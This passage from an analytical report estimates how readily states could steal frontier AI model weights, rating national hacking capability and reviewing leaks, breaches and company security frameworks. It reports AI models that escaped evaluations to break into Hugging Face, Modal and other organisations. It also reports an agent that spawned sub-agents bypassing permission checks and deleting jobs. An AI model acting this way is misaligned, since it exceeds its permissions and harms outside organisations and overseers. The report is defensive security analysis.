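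Iran is probably at the lower end of OC4. The U.S. Intelligence Community notes that it struggled to defend itself against Israeli cyber attacks and to respond in kind during the 12-day war of 2025. The war of 2026 then killed its supreme leader and, in Gabbard's account, left the regime largely degraded. Its hackers can still do damage. In March 2026 a group linked to Iran claimed to have erased 200,000 systems at an American medical technology company and taken 50 terabytes of data. If they did take that much, it is about nine times the size of the 5.6-terabyte version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which suggests that the size of a model's weights would not stop a thief from taking them from a company that monitors its outgoing data badly.

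### Israel and the leading Western services

The public record of hacking by Western states and their allies is thin, because most of the companies and governments that publish accounts of state hacking are Western and publish far more about their adversaries than about their friends. Most of what is known comes from leaks, journalism and a few high-profile operations.

The United States belongs at OC5 under any interpretation. IISS judged US offensive cyber capability to be probably more developed than any other country's, though largely undemonstrated. RAND reports that the Department of Defense alone allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020. The rating has little effect on the number of states that theft could add, because the United States already has its own frontier models.

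Israel is the most likely other candidate among America's partners. It reportedly worked with the United States to build Stuxnet, malware that damaged about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. Stuxnet reached machines that had no internet connection, and early versions circulated for more than two years before anyone identified it in 2010. In 2024 Israeli intelligence used front companies to sell Hezbollah thousands of pagers with explosives inside. An operation like that requires years of preparation and control of part of a supply chain, which hardly any other service has shown it can achieve. The index ranks Israel behind New Zealand, which shows how much a ranking built on public data can miss.

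Britain probably reaches OC5 as well, helped by close intelligence sharing with the United States. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicate that its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, hacked Belgacom, the main telecommunications company in Belgium, a NATO ally. The Netherlands is smaller but evidently skilled. Its services broke into the network of the SVR's hackers in 2014 and reportedly watched them through a security camera. The public learned of the operation only in 2018. France, Australia, Canada and Germany also have capable services, but it is unclear whether any of them could mount an OC5 operation without American help.

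The Belgacom hack also shows that allies spy on each other. A friendly government might well decide that stealing from an American AI company wasn't worth the damage to the relationship, but it would still have the ability to do so and could change its mind.

### How AI tools are changing the attackers

The evidence that states use AI in hacking has become much stronger since 2025. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations, and that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The group succeeded in only a few cases, and the model's output sometimes included credentials that did not work.

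In August 2026 the Financial Times reported what the Israeli security company Dream called the first near-autonomous AI attack on a government. According to Lee, up to eight AI agents mapped 21 Taiwanese government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records over four days in early July. Dream could not tell which model the attackers had used, and Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an intrusion by AI agents without naming a source. Another security company, TeamT5, found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attack volume after they began using DeepSeek and other open models for reconnaissance and malware development.

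The most prominent case became public in early December 2026. US officials told the New York Times that hackers tied to China had probably used an AI tool called Artex to breach several agencies. AsiaOne reports that the tool can automate attacks and move through many organisations in quick succession. IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026) describes Artex as open-source and says the victims included the Agriculture Department.

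This case is much weaker evidence of OC5 capacity than a breach of the CIA's secret networks would be. Breaking into a system that several agencies share is a serious intrusion, but the system the CIA used was an unclassified one for analysing open sources, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026). The headline of The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, however, called the CIA and FBI systems classified.

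Some specialists think people overstate AI's effect. Levi Gundert of the security company Recorded Future, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Western cyber alliances risk fragmenting in new world order*, argued in early 2026 that AI matters "not through autonomous attacks" but because it spreads deception at scale. The attack on Taiwan a few months later is strong evidence against his claim about autonomous attacks. Martin (2026) makes a better argument for caution in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, noting in mid-September that reports of software flaws had reached record levels without a proportionate rise in attacks. That observation predates the news about Artex and may already be out of date. Still, the known AI-assisted operations mostly show states doing more of what they could already do, and faster.

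The exception is finding zero-days. Martin describes an Anthropic report on a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to run an automated research programme and found several zero-days in a major security product. Two of the group's operators appeared to be undergraduates at a university in Hunan. Until recently, a supply of zero-days was a good sign of a mature state service or a very rich buyer. If students can now find them, a state with a modest cyber service can close part of the gap between OC3 and OC4, and OC4 states can attack more targets that keep their software up to date.

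AI helps much less with placing an agent inside a supplier or getting someone into a building. Defenders also have the same tools. Ferren and colleagues point out that AI can now find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them, but that it can also harden software at scale. The most reasonable adjustment to the state ratings is probably to raise weaker states by up to half a category and leave the top ones where they are. That adjustment could look too small within a year.

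### Likely ratings

The ratings below are judgements about the best operation each state could mount if it made the target a top priority. Confidence is high where a state's known operations come close to meeting the category's definition, and lower where the rating depends on reputation, alliances or a single case.

| State | Likely highest category | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
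| China | OC5 | Signing key theft, Salt Typhoon, very large workforce, access to reported software flaws | High |
| United States | OC5 | Budget, leaked records of operations, sole first-tier state for IISS | High |
| Russia | OC5 | SolarWinds, Microsoft email intrusion, experience with human agents | High on capacity, lower on spare capacity |
| Israel | OC5 | Stuxnet (reportedly joint), the pager operation | Medium to high |
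| United Kingdom | OC5 | Belgacom, close integration with US intelligence | Medium |
| France, Netherlands, Germany, Australia, Canada | OC4, perhaps OC5 with allied help | IISS ratings, Dutch access to Russian hackers | Medium for OC4, low for OC5 |
| North Korea | OC4 | Bybit theft, remote workers | Medium to high |
| Iran | OC4, at the lower end | Destructive attacks on weaker targets, poor showing against Israel | Medium to low |
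| South Korea, Vietnam, India and others | OC3 to OC4 | Mostly indices and scattered attributions | Low |

On these judgements, about five states, including the United States, could mount an OC5 operation, and at least seven more could reach OC4. The last row of the table is the weakest, because RAND considers many foreign intelligence agencies capable of OC4 operations, so the true number could easily be twenty or more.

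### How ratings go wrong

Ratings based on detected operations will tend to be too low, partly because, according to RAND, most groups behind advanced intrusions persist for years before anyone discovers them. The SolarWinds intrusion was discovered because the intruders stole from a security company, and the signing key theft because one government department was watching its email logs closely. Similar operations against less watchful victims may never have been discovered. Ferren and colleagues write that even the US government and its private partners have limited insight into the scope and methods of Chinese activity. AI may make this worse. Lee argues that attacks using Chinese models are harder to trace because the companies behind those models don't report misuse as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

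The time a victim takes to detect a theft affects estimates of when the theft happened, as well as of how capable the thief is. If a state copied a model's weights today and the victim took as long to notice as SolarWinds did, the theft would become public in early 2028. The lack of any publicly known state theft of frontier weights is therefore only weak evidence that none has happened, particularly in the past year or two.

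Some evidence makes states look more capable than they are. Taiwan's government networks faced 2.63 million intrusion attempts a day in 2025, according to a count Lee cites, but most attempts at that volume are automated probes that show little skill. Hackers exaggerate their successes, and victims sometimes exaggerate the skill of their attackers. A long list of breached agencies can also reflect years of neglected security.

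The other major error is to assume that a state able to steal weights has decided to do so. Even the most capable states mount so few OC5 operations that stealing weights has to compete with their other priorities. China puts great effort into gaining footholds in American infrastructure, Russia is fighting a war, North Korea needs money and weapons designs, and Iran's government is trying to survive. China has the clearest reason to give weights priority, since the U.S. Intelligence Community believes it aims to displace the United States as the global leader in AI by 2030. Public evidence doesn't show whether China has done so, and there is even less evidence about Russia.

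How much this matters depends on the target's defences. An ordinary OC4 operation exceeds what a company at or just below SL3, the reported level today, is meant to stop, so China, Russia or North Korea could try one without making the theft a top priority. Against SL4 defences, most ordinary OC4 operations should fail. The states at the top of the table would then have to commit one of their few OC5 operations, and those at OC4 would need unusual luck or an ally's help.

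## Reading the reported security lapses at AI companies

No state is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a frontier model. Seven security failures at AI companies since 2023 are reasonably well documented in public. In two of them weights leaked, both times apparently because someone with an authorized copy passed it on. The other five involved internal documents, the use of a restricted model, or AI models that broke out of the companies' own tests.

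### Two leaks of weights

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights to researchers who applied for them and accepted non-commercial terms. A week later, somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, so anyone could download them. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process and asked websites to remove copies, with little effect. About a week after the leak, a programmer released software that could run the smallest version on a laptop.

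Nobody had to break into Meta to leak LLaMA, because the company had already given copies to outsiders. The largest LLaMA model is also much smaller than current frontier models. At two bytes per weight, it takes up about 130 gigabytes, roughly a fortieth of the 5.6 terabytes for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If LLaMA was ever at the frontier, it did not stay there long, because OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 eleven days after the leak.

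The Mistral case is similar. In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model to Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and people who tried it soon suspected it came from the French company Mistral. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed this on X. He said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed copy of an old model. He also said Mistral had watermarked the copy with a hidden mark of its origin.

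Both leaks show that weights are only as safe as the least careful holder of a copy. A frontier company that keeps its weights on its own servers avoids the mistake Meta and Mistral made, but any copy it places with a partner or cloud provider brings back some of the risk.

The two leaks provide almost no evidence about how quickly a company would notice a theft by a state. They were discovered immediately because the leakers wanted the files to be public. An intelligence service would keep its copy secret, and a watermark helps only if the developer can examine the stolen model.

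### The intrusion into OpenAI's forum

Early in 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work. The hacker took details about the design of the company's AI from the posts but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its models (Jackson, *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, 2024). Executives told the staff in April 2023 and also informed the board. The public learned of it from the New York Times in July 2024, about 15 months later.

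OpenAI said it did not make the breach public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and was a private individual with no known link to a foreign government. It did not inform the FBI for the same reasons, according to SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI*. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI was wrong about the hacker, but it made that judgement without the FBI, and a state service could probably pass itself off as a lone hacker.

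The forum contained know-how. Its value is hard to judge from outside, because a forum might hold anything from office gossip to the key idea behind the next model.

The breach led Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager at OpenAI, to send the board a memo. According to Fortune (2024), the memo argued that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024. He called the dismissal politically motivated. An OpenAI spokeswoman quoted in Tech.co's *Why Did OpenAI Keep Its 2023 Hack Secret From The Public?* said that his raising these concerns "did not lead to his separation". OpenAI also disputed his description of its security.

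For judging whether a state could steal weights, his claim about the defences matters more than why he lost his job, and later evidence mostly supports it. In December 2026, the Financial Times placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, which is too low to stop a state, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*. OpenAI's defences were presumably no better in 2023.

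### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputer documents

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. He began copying confidential files to a personal account on 21 May 2022 and continued for about a year, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. During that time, a young Chinese technology company offered him a job as chief technology officer, and he then founded his own company in China. Prosecutors unsealed the charges in March 2024, nearly 22 months after the first upload.

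Ding took more than 2,000 pages about the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train and run large models. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists the designs of Google's AI chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and a custom network card, but no model weights. These documents would help a state build the computing systems that frontier AI needs, a task that takes years.

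Ding was still working at Google in December 2023, 19 months after the first upload, so the company had probably not yet discovered the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria, who presided over the trial, called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If an amateurish insider could copy documents for a year at one of the world's largest technology companies, an insider with professional support could presumably do better. That inference is weaker for weights than for documents, because a file of several terabytes is far larger than 2,000 pages and far fewer employees need access to it. The inference is also based on Google's defences in 2022 and 2023, which may have improved since.

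Whether this was espionage for a state is still disputed. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors had shown that he applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, writing that he wanted to help China reach an international level of computing power. In August the judge upheld the trade-secret counts but threw out the espionage counts, because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

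On 1 September a US court sentenced Ding to one day short of a year in prison, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, Miller wrote in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). The Justice Department is appealing against the dismissal of the espionage counts. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company, the start-up programme that had funded it and three related firms. China's commerce ministry objected, saying that China's progress in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

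Ding's case should not count as an example of a state operation while the ruling stands. But the court ruled on Ding's intent, and a government can benefit from stolen documents whatever the thief intended. Ding also received less than a year in prison, though each trade-secret count carried up to ten. An intelligence service could easily offer an employee enough money to make that risk look acceptable.

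### Outsiders using an unreleased model

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding software flaws, and gave access only to about 40 companies so that they could strengthen their defences first. A small group on the chat platform Discord began using it the same day. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group also used information that other hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that supplies AI training services. These details come from a Bloomberg report that Quiroz-Gutierrez summarised in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (2026).

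Bloomberg revealed the access about two weeks after it began, and the group proved its claim with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorised access" through a supplier's systems. That wording suggests the company learned of the problem from outside, though it may have known more than it said. It had found no sign that the group had reached Anthropic's core systems.

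The group gained access to the model but not to its weights. Anthropic still ran the model and could cut off that access, so a state in the group's position would not count as a capable actor. But access alone would give some states much of what they wanted. A hacking unit that needs the best available model for finding software flaws for only a few weeks has little reason to steal several terabytes of weights.

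The incident also shows how information from one supplier can help an intruder get in through another. David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, said that thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. Presumably far fewer people have access to the weights.

Lindner added that if a random Discord group had got in, China had already breached the model. This is a reasonable guess about access, because a capable service could have found a similar route. But he offered no evidence that China had done so, and access through a supplier would not have given it a copy of the weights.

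### AI models that broke out of tests

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems. Days later OpenAI said that its own models had carried out the attack during an evaluation (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #78*, 2026). The models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also got into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, usually passwords and access keys (International Business Times, *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules*, 2026). Modal Labs, a cloud company, confirmed that the models had compromised an account there too (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms*, 2026).

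The news prompted Anthropic to search more than 141,000 of its own test runs for anything similar. At the end of July it said its models had broken into three organisations, starting in April. Two of the organisations told Anthropic they had not noticed, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites later reports of similar incidents at Google and Meta.

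None of these accounts describes a theft of the developers' weights, but they show the companies' controls failing against an intruder already inside. The test environments should have been sealed off from the internet, and the companies wrongly believed they were. RAND's benchmark for SL4 relies heavily on isolated storage for weights, and a company that misjudges the isolation of a test environment could also misjudge the isolation of its weights. *Out of Bounds* (Mehta, 2026), a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, says the OpenAI incident exposed "deep flaws" in the security practices of frontier companies.

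The slow discovery at Anthropic is arguably the more worrying part. Anthropic had records of what its models had done and found the break-ins once it looked, but the earliest had gone unnoticed for around three months. A company that keeps good records but reviews them late can work out what a thief took, but not in time to prevent the theft.

These lapses are limited evidence of how easily a state could steal weights. The models started inside the companies' systems, using computing power the companies supplied, so they skipped the stage that outside attackers usually find hardest. Companies also have reason to guard the servers that hold weights more closely than those that run tests. All the large developers now know about the problem, so the same failure is less likely to recur than it was in July. The hundreds of secrets are harder to discount, because stolen credentials are a common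 route to weights and a human spy with the same access would have kept going.

### No confirmed theft, and how to interpret that

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The report mentions theft and leakage separately, so it evidently does not count the LLaMA and Mistral leaks as theft. It also mentions other breaches at leading AI companies, including the Russian intrusion into Microsoft's email. No confirmed case appears to have come to light in the year since.

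This could mean that no state has stolen frontier weights, or that at least one has and the public doesn't know. The time past incidents took to become public gives some idea of how strongly the lack of reports suggests that no theft has happened. The delays below are measured from the first unauthorised act.

| Incident | What got out | Until the company knew | Until the public knew | First public account |
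|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights | Almost at once | Almost at once | Anonymous post |
| Mistral, 2024 | Compressed weights of an old model | Days at most | Days at most | Anonymous upload |
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Discussions of model design | A few months at most | About 15 months or more | New York Times |
| Google documents, 2022–23 | More than 2,000 pages on AI supercomputers | Probably 19 months or more | Nearly 22 months | Justice Department |
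| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Use of a restricted model | Two weeks at most | About two weeks | Bloomberg |
| OpenAI test models, 2026 | Hundreds of stored secrets | Unclear | Unclear | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic test models, 2026 | Access to three outside organisations | About three months | Between three and four months | Anthropic |

The quick disclosures mostly came from people who wanted to disclose. Leakers posted the weights, the Discord group talked to a journalist, and Anthropic published its own findings. When the intruder wanted secrecy, as in the OpenAI and Google cases, the public found out more than a year later, as with SolarWinds. The typical delay is probably even longer, since these are only the cases that eventually surfaced.

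The forum case shows two delays, one before the company detects an intrusion and another before the public learns of it. OpenAI knew about the intrusion for more than a year before the public did, so silence may mean that a company has chosen not to disclose a breach. Newer incident-reporting rules, such as California's SB 53, can't shorten the first delay. They might shorten the second, though a report to a regulator does not necessarily become public.

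How far the silence should lower an estimate depends on how likely a theft is to stay secret. Let p be the probability, before considering the silence, that some state stole frontier weights in the past year, and let s be the chance that the public would still not know about such a theft. The revised probability is then ps / (1 − p + ps). If p is 30 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration, the silence lowers it to about 28 percent when s is 90 percent, 18 percent when s is 50 percent, and 8 percent when s is 20 percent. The record above suggests that s is perhaps 80 or 90 percent for a competent state theft in the past year, which makes the silence nearly worthless as evidence.

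The lack of public reports is stronger evidence against older thefts than against recent ones. If a state had stolen GPT-4 in 2023, a defector, an investigator or a careless official would have had more than three years to reveal it. But a model stolen in 2023 would not make anyone a capable actor today. By the end of 2025, the leading open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a stolen model loses most of its advantage within about a year. Recent thefts therefore matter most for a current count, and they are also the least likely to have become public.

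The behaviour of governments and companies provides some better evidence that theft has not happened. The US government has been willing to accuse China over AI. It imposed sanctions over Ding's documents, and eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three agencies accused six Chinese firms of industrial-scale distillation in September 2026. The government would probably want to publicise a theft of weights too, if it knew of one and could say so without revealing how it knew.

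The distillation campaigns are decent evidence that Chinese AI companies don't have the weights of the leading American models, because companies that had them would have much less reason to collect the models' outputs on that scale. They are only slight evidence about whether the Ministry of State Security has them, because an intelligence service might well keep a stolen model for its own use. Sharing it with six commercial companies would greatly increase the chance of exposure.

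It seems more likely than not that no state held a stolen copy of a current frontier model in late 2026, mainly because the theft is difficult, states have other priorities, and there is no positive sign of it. The absence of public confirmation is little further evidence. A probability of 10 to 35 percent that at least one state had a copy seems defensible, though someone with access to classified reporting could reasonably put it well above or below that range.

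### Using the cases in an estimate

These cases are most useful as a minimum for what a state service could do. People with little money and no state backing got into an internal forum, copied Google's documents for a year and used a restricted model from the day it was announced. These look like efforts at OC3 or below on RAND's scale, so an assessor should assume that an OC4 service could do at least as much. That probably justifies a higher estimate of the risk of theft through employees and suppliers than ratings of a company's technical defences alone would suggest.

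They are much less useful for estimating the chance that an attack on weights would succeed. None of the seven involved a publicly confirmed attempt by a state to reach the weights of a frontier model. The forum hacker did not reach the systems that hold OpenAI's models, but it's unclear whether the defences stopped the hacker or the hacker never tried. Nobody has published a count of failed attempts either, which would be needed to calculate a success rate.

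Most of the reported cases involve insiders, suppliers or carelessness, but most state thefts may not, because such failures tend to become public. Insiders end up in court, and careless mistakes leave copies in public. A state that used stockpiled zero-days or tampered with hardware before delivery would leave much less evidence for journalists or prosecutors to find.

The number of known incidents also doesn't show which company is easiest to steal from. OpenAI and Anthropic appear most often here, partly because they attract the most attention and partly because they reported their own incidents. Three of the break-ins on Anthropic's record are known only because it searched its test runs. A company with no known incidents may have excellent security, or it may not have looked for break-ins.

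## Judging how well the leading companies are protected now

The known incidents provide little evidence of how well the companies guard the weights themselves. Better evidence came in August 2026, when Anthropic described the limits of its own protection, and in December, when the Financial Times reported how outside reviewers had rated Anthropic and OpenAI. According to both accounts, the defences fall well short of what it would take to stop a capable state.

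### The December 2026 ratings

The Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Reuters, in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post, said that it could not verify the story and that neither company immediately answered its questions.

Two former US officials have criticized OpenAI's and Anthropic's security on the record. Brianna Rosen, who worked at the National Security Council and has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and well below what they would need against a state like China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, saw a mismatch between what the companies say about the risks of AI and what they spend on security (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). She also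 said the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

Rosen's version is slightly harsher than the reported rating, which allows that a company may reach SL3. The difference matters when the thief is a criminal or a lone insider, but much less when it is a state, because SL3 is not designed to stop states.

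In a reply that Faisal reports, Anthropic disputed how the story characterised the assessments and said RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. That is a reasonable complaint, but the lack of access could as easily have made the rating too high as too low. An outside reviewer may miss defences that the company keeps quiet about, but will also miss a forgotten copy of the weights or a log that somebody switched off, and has to take the company's word that its controls work. On the day the story appeared, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called for independent evaluators to have access to AI developers' internal systems. Giving RAND that access would settle much of the argument.

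The unnamed sources and Rosen may all be drawing on the same few reviews, so their agreement is weaker evidence than separate inspections would be. The story also covers only two companies, and no comparable rating of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer seems to be public.

### What Anthropic said about itself in August

In mid-August 2026, Anthropic published its second Risk Report, an assessment of the dangers its models pose, with an appendix on weight security. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, Anthropic designed its current protections to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. The company treats sophisticated insiders and state attackers who combine new zero-days as out of scope, and says that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop them.

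Anthropic's admission about its own security deserves a lot of weight, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses to customers and regulators. Its claim about other companies deserves less, because it presumably can't inspect their defences and it looks better if none of them has solved the problem either.

Anthropic calls these protections ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3, but the two treat insiders differently. RAND expects a system at SL3 to withstand an insider acting without state support. ASL-3 originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees whom a state has recruited or coerced. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, a revision it described as minor in its change log (Anthropic, 2026). Eight days later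 it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3.

The revision matters for an estimate of theft by states because ASL-3 no longer covers any employee whom an intelligence service has recruited. A company could therefore also meet ASL-3 in full and still fall short of SL3, depending on which insiders it considers sophisticated. The December rating would then be consistent with Anthropic's statements about its own standard.

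The appendix lists ten controls, including two-party approval for access to weights, blocking all software not on an approved list, hardware security keys, and limits on how fast data can leave the network. The limits on data speed make large files slow to steal. If a thief could send out only ten megabits a second without setting off an alarm, the 5.6-terabyte version of Kimi K3.1 Pro would take about 52 days to steal. But Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which, so a reader can't tell whether the bandwidth limit has exceptions. It makes sense to hide these details from attackers, but without them assessors can't tell how much protection the controls provide.

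In one incident in the report, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic learned what had happened because of the deletion. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the incident, but its monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of the sensitive machines. An insider who copied the weights would leave the original in place, so no deletion would alert Anthropic to the theft.

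Anthropic expects protecting model weights to get harder. It is adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and its models are improving faster than its defences. It also argues that as it closes other ways of exploiting its models, such as distillation, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive. The added computing capacity is the easiest of these for outsiders to check, since companies usually announce large computing deals.

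The report also disclosed a stronger model that Anthropic has no current plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Such a model is an especially attractive target, but may be easier to guard because Anthropic doesn't have to serve it to customers.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 doesn't have that advantage, although the company restricts it to invited organisations because of its hacking ability. The publicly available Fable 5 has the same weights and differs only in the filters that block dangerous requests. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights from the servers that run it for the public would therefore have Mythos 5.

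### What the companies promise

Most large developers publish a safety framework, a document that sets out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Weight security is one of the most common elements. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 11 frameworks that cover it and nine that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The frameworks differ a lot in which attackers they commit the company to stopping.

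| Company | Framework | Promise on weights | Attackers left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | ASL-3 or better | State hackers with new zero-days, sophisticated insiders, insiders working for a state |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Roughly SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on the model's capabilities | States, unless the model can largely automate AI research |
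| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Stronger security controls for models with "High" capability | No category of attacker named |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Enough to stop a motivated non-state actor | States |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | For the riskiest models, protection as far as feasible and commercially practicable | No category of attacker named |

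Developers revise these frameworks often (Anthropic issued four new versions between April and July 2026), so an assessor should check whether the 2025 versions have been replaced. A framework also sets only a minimum, and actual security can be much better. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends only about SL2 for models that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, but this is weak evidence that Google's actual protection is that low, because the company has defended itself against state hackers since at least 2009.

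A security promise that names no attacker is arguably worse than one that openly excludes states, because outsiders can't tell whether the company has kept it. OpenAI's framework is vague about attackers, but it commits the company to halting further development if a model reaches "Critical" capability, until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. That commitment may soon be tested, since Axios reported in August that OpenAI was slowing a model's release because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

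Anthropic used to make a similar promise. Its first policy, in 2023, committed it to pausing if it could not put the required protections in place, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The version in force since July 2026 separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For the industry, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly at SL4 for models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate the work of top research teams. The company says it cannot commit to that alone, arguing that if one developer paused to improve its protections while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

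The argument has some merit, but every company could use it as an excuse for staying near SL3. A developer could harden its weights without pausing, though its research would slow. Rosen, as quoted by Mehta, accepts that isolating systems and restricting employees' access could slow the companies down, but still thinks they should do it.

The leading Chinese developers have published much less about protecting weights. Seventeen Chinese companies signed industry commitments in December 2024 that cover data and infrastructure security in general terms. Developers that publish the weights of their best models, as Moonshot AI does, have little to protect after release, though an unreleased model would still be worth stealing. China's own government probably doesn't need to steal from these companies, so their security matters mainly as a defense against other states, such as Russia or North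 Korea.

### What the law requires

GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU. The rules in California and the EU don't explicitly require a company to withstand an attack by a capable state.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, places its main duties on developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders and outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a company can apparently comply while stating that its security won't stop states from stealing its weights. In December 2025, just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework that includes a description of how it protects weights, according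 to Anthropic's *voluntary commitments*.

SB 53 makes published claims somewhat more reliable, because it forbids these developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It is much less useful for finding out about thefts. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. An intelligence service that quietly copied a model would usually cause neither, at least at first.

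The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "adequate" cybersecurity for the models and the buildings and machines that hold them. The code of practice that the EU published in July 2025 gives companies a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign it must name the attackers they intend to stop, including outsiders without state backing, insiders, and any other attackers they expect. A company that publicly warns about Chinese espionage would find it awkward to argue that it doesn't expect state attackers, but the code largely lets each company choose its security level.

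The code is stricter than SB 53 on disclosure. Signatories must report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of it, whether or not anyone was hurt. However, the code exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and xAI signed the chapter that contains these duties. Meta declined to sign, though the AI Act itself still applies to it.

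### Evidence an assessor should ask for

The most informative evidence would be an independent test in which skilled attackers try to reach the weights, both from outside the company and from an ordinary employee's account. The results should include how far they got and how long the defenders took to notice. Public tests fall well short of this. In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI deserves credit for inviting such attempts, but breaking into one of its systems is far short of copying its weights. Evidence that the three had tried and failed to reach the weights would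 be more useful than the break-in itself.

In a deeper but narrower test in early 2026, Anthropic let a staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spend three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has fixed some of them.

An assessor should also count the people who can copy the weights, not just use the model. Some of RAND's experts wanted that number to be in the low tens. The count should include system administrators, staff at cloud providers, and anyone who can change the software that enforces limits on access. By late 2026 it should also include AI agents that work with an employee's permissions, since an intruder who controls such an agent gets the same access.

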